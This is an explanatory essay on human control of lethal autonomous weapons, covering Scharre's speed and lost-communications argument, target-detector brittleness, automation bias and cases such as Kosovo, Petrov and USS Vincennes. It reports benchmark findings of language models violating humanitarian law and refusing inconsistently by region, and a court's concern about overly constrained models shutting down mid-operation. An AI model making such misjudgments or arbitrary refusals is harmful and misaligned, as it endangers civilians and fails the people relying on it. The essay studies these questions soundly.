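# Humans in the loop of lethal autonomous weapons: the arguments from judgment, speed and lost communications

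## What the human in the loop does, and the argument for removing that person

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone activates it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this as the predominant definition, though no international agreement establishes it. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, have held talks on such weapons since 2014. A recurring issue in those talks, and in the policies of individual armed forces, is whether a person should have to approve each lethal attack.

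Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In his October 2018 briefing slides, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, he argued that no machine would match human cognition for the foreseeable future, so the reasons for removing the human were speed and lost communications. Weighing that argument requires some idea of what the human does.

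### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on a target or group of targets, from detection to the assessment of the result. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain, and CNAS (2021) also calls it a "detect-to-engage" sequence.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the example of a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. The radar *searches* the sky and *detects* an echo. A computer helps to *identify* it and passes the result to the pilot, who has no picture of the target and relies on its altitude, its speed, the coded signals that identify friendly aircraft, and a sense of the overall situation. The pilot *decides* whether to attack this particular aircraft. In the *attack*, the missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its own sensor and homes in on what it finds there, and the pilot may have no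 way to call it back. Finally, someone has to *assess* whether the missile hit and whether to fire again.

A person or a machine can do the work at any of these steps. In this example, machines do most of it and the pilot keeps the decision. Several people may share that decision. Scharre (2021) points out in an interview, *What degree of human involvement should there be*, that before a ship fires a cruise missile, planners choose targets, others approve the list, a commander authorises the launch, and somebody else may press the button. This is one reason *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. A rule that covers only the missile could miss software that shaped the choice of target much earlier.

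### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers sort weapons by what the person can do at the step of deciding.

A weapon with a human *in the loop* cannot attack a target until a person has approved it. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, works this way. Its radars find and track an incoming round, and its software marks off a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. An operator, who does not aim the gun, then checks that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that the air around it is clear, and presses a button to approve the attack.

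With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has such a mode for attacks that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot.

With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, and nobody can intervene in time. The standard example is the Harpy, a drone that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air defence radars by crashing into them. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI says on its website that a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area until it picks up a radar signal that meets its criteria, then dives at the source. People choose the class of target and the area, but not the particular radar.

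Israel has sold the Harpy to India, Turkey, South Korea and China, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates its abilities to the early 1990s. So taking the human out of the loop did not require modern AI, since a fairly simple sensor can find a radar by its transmissions. Scharre defines autonomy by the functions a machine performs, not by its intelligence. In the 2021 interview, he argues that sorting weapons by intelligence is largely fruitless because people tend to stop calling a machine autonomous once somebody has built it and they can see how it works.

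The same hardware can also move between categories, depending on its settings and the operator's orders. IAI offers a 50-kilogram radar-hunting weapon with a choice between "man in the loop" and fully autonomous operation. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites.

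### Why a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Weapons with a human on the loop count as autonomous because they do not wait for approval.

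The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous, even though it has its own sensor, steers itself and often can't be recalled, like the Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz explain why by comparing the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy's sensor may be no more sophisticated, but with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours. A HARM fired into an area with no known radar will almost certainly be wasted, so whoever launches it must already have a specific target in mind, which someone launching a Harpy doesn't need.

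This is a sensible way to separate the two, but it rests on flight time and search area, which come in degrees. The phrase "specific target groups" has a similar softness. Just Security imagines a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a formation of tanks, twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Did the operator select each of those tanks, or are the drones now choosing for themselves? The directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of a group, and does not settle how far that formation may dissolve before the selection lapses. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.)

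*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, most of which the Pentagon would call autonomous. Two officials who both endorse semi-autonomous weapons could therefore have different weapons in mind.

### Three jobs for one person

The loss from removing the human in the loop depends on what that person was doing. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three jobs that person does and illustrates them with an incident from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo.

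On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. Their weapon, the AGM-130, had an infrared camera in its nose, and an officer in the aircraft steered it using the camera's picture. The crew launched it at coordinates from an operations centre and could not see the radar at first. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

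The officer was the *essential operator*, because the weapon needed that steering to hit anything accurately. The officer was also a *moral agent*, who judged that destroying this target was not worth the harm to what appeared to be a church. Finally, the officer was a *fail-safe*, who could notice that the attack rested on a wrong assumption and stop it.

A person can do one of these jobs without doing the others. The crew doesn't have to steer a satellite-guided bomb, but they can still call off the strike if the bomb has a data link and they can see the target area. Airline pilots work largely as fail-safes for an autopilot. Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's work in many weapons, and often to do it better. He thinks the roles of moral agent and fail-safe may be far harder to automate.

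Scharre's case for the fail-safe depends on how much damage a faulty weapon can do before anyone corrects it. With a human in the loop, the weapon stops after each engagement and waits, so a person has a chance to catch the fault before the next attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon may make several wrong attacks before the supervisor understands what is happening. If nobody can intervene, it could continue until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time. Scharre compares the person in the loop to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading before one failure sets off the next. The comparison slightly overstates the person's reliability, since a circuit breaker trips automatically and a tired operator may fail to act. Scharre concedes that without training and a culture of active judgment, the human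 is in the loop "in name only".

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "in the loop" confuses two different arrangements. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting the colleague to act on it. An engineer's control loop takes in sensor readings and sends back instructions that change what the machine does. A seller or a ministry can use the phrase to suggest control when it has arranged only for information. The paper is mainly about civilian decision software, and its criticism does not apply to the F-15E officer, who received a picture and sent back steering commands. It applies much more to a person who approves one entry after another in a list that software has drawn up. Both are "in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify what each of them could see, how long they had, or whether a refusal would have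 changed anything.

### The centaur

Scharre prefers a design called the *centaur*, a human-machine team in which the machine does what it does best and the person remains the moral agent and fail-safe. The idea comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he founded a form of the game in which a human and a computer play on the same side. In 2016 Scharre held that such teams beat both the best humans and the best computers. He saw C-RAM as the military version, because its software tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the operator is there to handle situations its designers did not foresee.

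Combining a human with an AI may not always help. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI teams did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly on decision tasks. Teaming improved results where the human was at least as good as the AI and worsened them where the AI was better, so the case for the centaur weakens as the machine improves. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, object on different grounds. They expect future teams to look more like the minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body, with people working under the direction of an AI.

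### The argument in numbered steps

Scharre's 2018 slide puts the case in a few lines. Written out in full, it runs:

1. For the foreseeable future, no machine will have the "breadth, robustness, and flexibility of human cognition".
2. A decision to attack calls for those qualities.
3. So a person should stay in the loop wherever a person can do the job.
4. A person cannot do it when the engagement moves faster than people can respond.
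5. A person cannot do it when an uncrewed vehicle has lost communications with its operator.
6. So speed and lost communications are the reasons to take the human out.

Steps 2 and 3 are not on the slide, but the argument fails without them. The Kosovo case shows the three qualities in step 1 most clearly. Breadth is knowing what a steeple is while looking for a radar. Robustness is continuing to perform well when conditions change, and flexibility is being able to drop an instruction that no longer fits. Their opposite is *brittleness*, the tendency of a system that works well in familiar conditions to fail sharply in unfamiliar ones. Scharre grants that machines are often more capable than people at narrow tasks, but his claim is about what happens when the task stops being narrow.

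The list of exceptions is probably too short, because an army might have enough time and a working communications link but too few people to approve every target. Scharre and Horowitz include savings in personnel among the attractions of automation, and Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator.

A more basic difficulty is that the steps are of different kinds. The claim about cognition is an undated forecast about machines, which progress in AI could overturn, while the two exceptions concern the time available and the radio link. If the forecast failed, much of the case for the human as fail-safe would fail too, even with plenty of time and a perfect link. The case for the human as moral agent might survive. In the 2021 interview, Scharre suggests imagining robots that can do anything we want, and then asking what role humans should still have in lethal decisions, and why.

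If the forecast does hold, the exceptions show only that no person is available, not that the machine is fit to take over. Holding fire is still an option. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, accepts that autonomy has real value when decisions must be fast or communications fail, but argues that the fragility of current AI models is most dangerous in those same conditions.

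Speed and cognition are also less separate than they appear on the slide, because the time a person needs to be useful depends on how good the machine is. In a footnote to his 2016 discussion of chess, Scharre observed that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected that limit to lengthen as computers improved, until the human added nothing however long the game.

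## Whether machines still lack the breadth and flexibility of human judgment

Scharre's forecast mentions breadth, robustness and flexibility, and a machine could have one of these without the others. A chess program is very robust within chess but has no breadth. A well-read person who panics under fire has breadth without robustness. In war, a machine must also be robust against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

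The forecast was that no machine would match people on all three, so it stays true as long as machines fall short on any one of them. How much that shortfall matters depends on the weapon and where an army uses it.

### A girl with goats and a false alarm

Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* recounts Scharre's example of flexible judgment from his time as a reconnaissance team leader. His team was on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, looking for Taliban fighters, when a girl of perhaps five or six circled its position with a herd of goats. The soldiers soon realised that she was reporting their location by radio. Under the laws of war as Scharre reads them, she was an enemy combatant and the team could have shot her. Some lawyers would instead call her a civilian who had lost her protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The team did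 not consider shooting her an option, but Scharre believes that a robot programmed to comply with the laws of war would have fired. He asks how anyone could write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right.

The story shows that people can decline to use a permission the law gives them, but it is weaker evidence about what machines cannot do. Anyone who has heard it can add a rule against shooting small children. The harder problem is the next case, which nobody has thought of yet. Scharre's robot applies only a legal checklist. That was a fair picture of weapon software in 2018, but a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can explain why people recoil from shooting a child. Whether it would act on those reasons with poor information and orders to the contrary is a separate question. The story also describes one disciplined team, and other soldiers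 have made much worse choices.

The other famous case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in the bunker that received data from satellites built to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

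Petrov's broader knowledge made up for the warning system's lack of robustness. He knew enough about nuclear strategy to see that the reported attack made no sense, and the satellites were not designed to take strategy into account. The case is therefore good evidence that a human can act as a fail-safe. But it is famous because he turned out to be right, and he later put the odds of that at about even. An officer who reasoned the same way would have dismissed a small attack that was real. Petrov's job was also to report, while others would decide whether to launch. Engineers could program much of his reasoning, for instance by requiring a second sensor to confirm any attack, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and Petrov did not need to.

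### Why image recognition fails in new conditions

Engineers now call the satellites' problem *domain shift*, meaning that the conditions in use differ from those the designers prepared for. It affects modern image detectors because they learn from a set of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. Training software adjusts millions of numbers inside the detector until its boxes and labels match theirs. The detector can match them without learning what a tank is. It learns whatever separates tanks from other things in those pictures, which may include the background, the light, or the outline of a gun barrel against the sky. Researchers call such cues shortcuts. When the cue disappears, accuracy drops, even though a person would still see a tank.

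Many ordinary changes can cause this. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of spotting landmines on the ground from drones and ground robots, lists soil, vegetation, shadows, season, slope, camera angle and the movement of the vehicle carrying the camera. An enemy can also add changes on purpose.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 both whether the label is right and how closely the box fits the vehicle, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken at ground level, in which the vehicles remained clearly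 visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. Confusing the types could be a serious mistake in a war, since they included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90.

The same experiment shows that people can repair some of this brittleness. Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to paint camouflage onto their training pictures, and the score rose to 69.9 with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, apparently because the detector had to learn from partial views.

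The repair worked best for disguises already covered by the image editor's training. It handled foliage and netting well but did badly with multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye, and which rarely appears in ordinary picture collections. For this camouflage, the edited pictures if anything lowered the detector's score, from 75.4 to 70.9, though the margins of error were wide. After the researchers adjusted the editor using only 14 pairs of images, the score rose to 76.5. But someone still has to photograph an enemy's new camouflage before the editor can be trained on it.

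Detectors perform worse on footage taken from the air. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that no public model could have seen in training. A European consortium had filmed the footage in France and Norway, partly in rain and snow and with some targets behind trees. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. On aerial footage, the best detector scored 27.1% under a lenient standard, which requires the box drawn around a target to overlap the true one by half. Under a stricter standard, no model reached 10% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. People who appeared large in the frame were much easier to detect, and every detector used without extra training scored at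 least 58% on them.

These figures probably understate what an army could field. Nobody had trained the detectors on military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. The score also penalised a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is only to detect the tank. But the test was too easy in another respect, because it put military and civilian vehicles into a single class. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would still have to judge the threat. Even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a soldier from a civilian.

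### Twenty soldiers among a thousand civilians

Even an accurate detector can mark more civilians than soldiers as targets when most of the people it scans are civilians. Suppose a town contains 20 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, and a drone's software detects 95% of the soldiers and mistakes 2% of the civilians for soldiers. It marks 19 soldiers (95% of 20) and 20 civilians (2% of 1,000). Its maker could still truthfully advertise that it detects 95% of soldiers and clears 98% of civilians.

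In general, with S soldiers, C civilians, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of correct identifications is dS / (dS + fC). The number of civilians for each soldier therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. A few invented variations show how far the result can move:

| Situation | Soldiers marked | Civilians marked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 19 | 20 | 49% |
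| All but 50 civilians have left | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Camouflage cuts detection to 60% | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| Unfamiliar clothing raises false alarms to 5% | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| A second sensor clears nine in ten of the wrongly marked civilians and keeps 95% of the soldiers | 18 | 2 | 90% |

The second sensor helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both may mistake a farmer carrying a long tool over one shoulder for a rifleman. The figures also cover only identification. The law forbids attacking soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, even if a machine correctly identifies them as soldiers.

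Sparrow and Henschke argue that context can favor the machine. They suggest that in a particular area or engagement, every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and that existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. C in the formula is then close to zero, and even a mediocre detector rarely marks a civilian as a target. This is persuasive for submarines but less so for tanks, which may belong to one's own side, carry camouflage like that in Stein and colleagues' photographs, or have a crew that has surrendered. Somebody also has to establish that the area is free of civilians and will stay so until the weapon arrives.

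### The forecast in December 2026

General-purpose AI models now prove major theorems and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same models can discuss church architecture, radar and the law of war. So one can no longer simply deny that machines have breadth, as Scharre's slide did in 2018. The prediction that they would lack it for the "foreseeable future" held for about eight years at most. A current model would probably recognize a steeple in a clear picture, whatever it had been told to look for.

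Success in mathematics and software is weaker evidence of robustness. In both fields, someone can check whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests, and a model can discard a bad attempt and start again. Nobody can undo a strike, and often nobody finds out for certain who was killed. In war, an opponent may also alter the situation to mislead the system, which mathematicians don't usually have to deal with.

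Some evidence on machines' legal judgment comes from *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested language models on 136 military scenarios and checked their decisions against international humanitarian law, which requires armies to spare civilians. Every model fell short to some extent. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The most advanced models avoided the worst errors, but when they had to balance several military objectives at once, they sometimes misjudged proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

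The models also refused some scenarios, but none set in the post-Soviet region, although those were just as violent as the others. This looks like a new form of brittleness, since the location of an attack should not affect whether a model refuses. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so its violation rates may overstate those of current models.

Proportionality is hard to score because there is no generally agreed answer key. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which had language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, gets round this by separately measuring how often a model makes two kinds of strike. The first is strikes on purely civilian targets, where any figure above zero points to a breach of the law. The second is strikes on infrastructure that serves both civilians and the military, which may be lawful depending on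 the harm expected and the precautions taken. A high figure for the second kind shows that a model often makes strikes that may or may not be lawful, but does not show how well it judges proportionality in those cases.

There is even less evidence on surrender. *WARBENCH*'s named categories of violation do not include attacks on people who are surrendering. Recognising surrender means inferring intent from signs such as raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle, and an enemy can fake all of these. If a weapon always held fire at a white cloth, enemy fighters would soon use one to protect themselves. If its designers trained it to discount white cloths, it would kill people who were really surrendering. Civilian status can be just as hard to recognise. The Afghan girl was a possible target because of a radio and what she was saying into it, while her appearance would have suggested that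 she was not one.

These studies also test perception and legal judgment separately, whereas an actual attack requires both. The detectors had real images but no legal question to answer, while the language models received the facts in writing. Much of the difficulty in an attack lies in getting from a blurred picture to the sentence "this man is wounded and has dropped his weapon". None of the four studies tests the whole process against an opponent who is trying to deceive the system. The forecast about robustness therefore still looks right for small image detectors. It is mostly untested for the best general models, which is a poor basis for trusting them with a weapon but does not prove that they would fail. Flexibility is also mostly untested. A model that can explain why a rule doesn't fit has some flexibility, but there is not yet evidence that it would notice the problem in time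 without being prompted.

### What fits on a small drone

A weapon can use a model with excellent judgment only if it has access to a computer that can run the model. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military AI system often do not apply to another, because the systems have so little in common. The same caution applies to praise, so we can infer little about the software inside a missile from a model's ability to prove theorems in a data centre.

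Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the openly available models in *WARBENCH*, has about 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested typically have tens of millions, thousands of times fewer. Even compressed to half a byte each, the Qwen model's parameters take up about 200 gigabytes. A small drone's computer may have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, and it runs on the same battery that keeps the drone in the air.

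Shrinking a model usually reduces its ability. In Liezenga and colleagues' test, the larger detectors did better. In *WARBENCH*, small models built to run on local devices committed basic violations of the law, while advanced models tended to go wrong on subtle points. The models most likely to have broad judgment are therefore not the ones that would run on board a weapon.

An army could instead leave the large model in a data centre and send it the drone's video, but a link that can carry video to a remote model can usually carry it to a person too. A remote model might therefore replace the human where decisions have to be fast or operators are scarce. It would not help with Scharre's other exception, lost communications, because jamming that cuts off the operator also cuts off the data centre. One intermediate option is Titan, a military truck from the American software company Palantir,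 which Wood and colleagues describe as having enough computing power on board to support AI targeting without access to the cloud. A truck near the front shortens the link, but the drone still needs one.

Some weapons already carry trained software. The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace, can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without its operator. Its developers trained it on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose still images with care, and 800,000 varied stills could teach a detector far more than ten hours of film. The frames need to cover the conditions in which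 soldiers will fire the missile, and the total doesn't show whether they do.

Small models are improving too, and larger aircraft have room for larger computers. The gap is probably temporary, though it could last a long time for cheap drones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon quarreled publicly with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over the reliability of AI in weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons in its Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop all such limits and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable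 enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", so he was not objecting in principle. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody has solved. He also asked who would oversee a large army of drones with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot. Better engineering might remove the worry about unpredictability, but it would make the question of oversight more pressing.

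The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, rejected Amodei's fear, saying the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (AP, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*). That is much weaker than a commitment to keep a human in the loop, since somebody is involved in launching any weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Parnell calling the demand to use Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would stop the company from jeopardising operations and potentially putting troops at risk.

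SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. The military was working on procedures that would allow different degrees of autonomy depending on the risk.

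Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. He also said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Michael's examples show a weakness in excluding all fully autonomous weapons. Read literally, Amodei's definition of such weapons covers automatic missile defence, where there may be no civilians to confuse with the target. But shooting down a missile or a drone is a narrow task, and success at it would not show that a general model can pick out soldiers in a town. Michael also said that autonomy will be real "someday" and that only early versions exist so far, which is fairly close to Amodei's view. Much of the dispute was about whether the supplier or the armed forces should decide when a model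 is good enough.

The courts have so far addressed the Pentagon's alleged retaliation against Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

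The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Amodei was also worried about reliability, but about a system attacking the wrong people rather than one stopping when the military needs it. The ruling does not establish that current AI can choose targets safely. Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

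### Machines that think and people who carry

Amodei, like Scharre, treats judgment as what people contribute. Sparrow and Henschke think this gets the division of labour backwards. Chess and mathematics turned out to be easier to automate than walking over rough ground, handling objects and making sense of a cluttered scene, which is the opposite of what researchers once expected. If that pattern holds, armies will find it easier to automate the work of officers than that of soldiers who dig trenches.

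Sparrow and Henschke use the Amazon warehouse as their civilian model. Software selects what to ship and directs workers to each item through a handheld device. It stores goods wherever that saves time, so the workers could not find anything without it. Sparrow and Henschke expect artillery to work the same way, with people towing and loading guns that a computer aims at targets it has selected. An infantry soldier might wear a headset that marks threats, using data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras. Because the system would have data on the whole district while the soldier could see only one street, overruling it could get people killed, and in time soldiers would treat its advice as an order.

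They also think armies will have moral reasons to accept this, because faster and better-informed decisions could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They are still uneasy about it, because it seems wrong to them for a machine to send people to their deaths, even though human commanders do so too. They find it hard to see how machines could be permitted to kill people if it is wrong for machines to give people orders.

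The part of this argument about thinking has held up well since 2023, but the part about perception is weaker. Sparrow and Henschke list perception as hard for machines, and Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors failed there. Sparrow and Henschke answer that a machine can combine more sources than a person could follow at once. That should help when the sources make different mistakes, as with the second sensor, but help less against an enemy who has prepared a deception for several of them.

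They also concede that machines do not yet direct military operations better than people, and blame simulations that represent real weapons and terrain poorly. Air combat may be an exception. Wood and colleagues report that software from the German company Helsing has flown a Gripen fighter jet, with a human on board to supervise, against a piloted one. Helsing says the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. There is no comparable way to practise telling combatants from civilians in a real town.

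If Sparrow and Henschke are right, keeping people on the battlefield will not keep them in charge of the decision to attack. The crew loading a howitzer, for example, may not know what the gun is firing at. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that a similar problem already exists with C-RAM, Scharre's model of a "centaur", or human-machine team, because its operator is unlikely to override it.

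## How well people supervise weapons

Scharre's argument for a human in the loop assumes that the human adds judgment. The doubt about C-RAM operators applies to anyone who supervises a weapon. Investigators and psychologists have collected evidence on it since the 1980s.

Supervisors can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert appeared.

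Suppose a machine misidentifies a share *e* of the objects it reports. Its supervisor catches a share *c* of those mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *o* of the correct reports. The supervisor reduces the total number of mistakes only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*.

It is hard for a supervisor to improve on a good machine, as some invented figures illustrate. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the supervisor catches 80% of its mistakes, supervision reduces the total number of mistakes only if the supervisor wrongly overrules fewer than about one in 120 correct reports. If a better machine is wrong 0.1% of the time and a bored supervisor catches only 10% of its mistakes, one wrong intervention in 10,000 is enough to cancel the benefit. These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad, although killing a civilian is usually worse than letting a soldier escape.

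People also tend to catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. After a machine has been right for weeks, checking it again feels pointless, and people's attention drifts.

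Supervisors' skills also fade without practice. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a US Army briefing found that Patriot air defence officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. Even an alert, skilled reviewer can't do much if the organisation's quota or time limit leaves no time for a real check.

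### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and the assessments that two senior officers added to it.

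The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft accurately, and its recordings show a steady climb. The crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves, and they first labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then used separate equipment to request the aircraft's identification signal and received, at least once, a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had to move the range setting by hand to follow the aircraft but had left it on the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

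From then on, most of the crew believed an F-14 was coming towards them, though one officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. When the aircraft was within about 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, noted that the petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A medical team that included a psychiatrist suggested the explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit.

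The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between first detecting the aircraft and the decision to fire. Captain Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and Crist estimated that he actually had less than one minute to decide. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Meanwhile, Rogers was directing a gun battle with one of the ship's guns out of action, and at one point a hard turn at 30 knots made the ship heel sharply.

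The two reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude too. If Crist was right, one glance at a display might have saved the airliner, whereas Crowe's view implies that the crew would probably have fired anyway, because they had too little time to prove the aircraft harmless. Crowe was not a detached judge, though. He had earlier told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the inquiry contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows.

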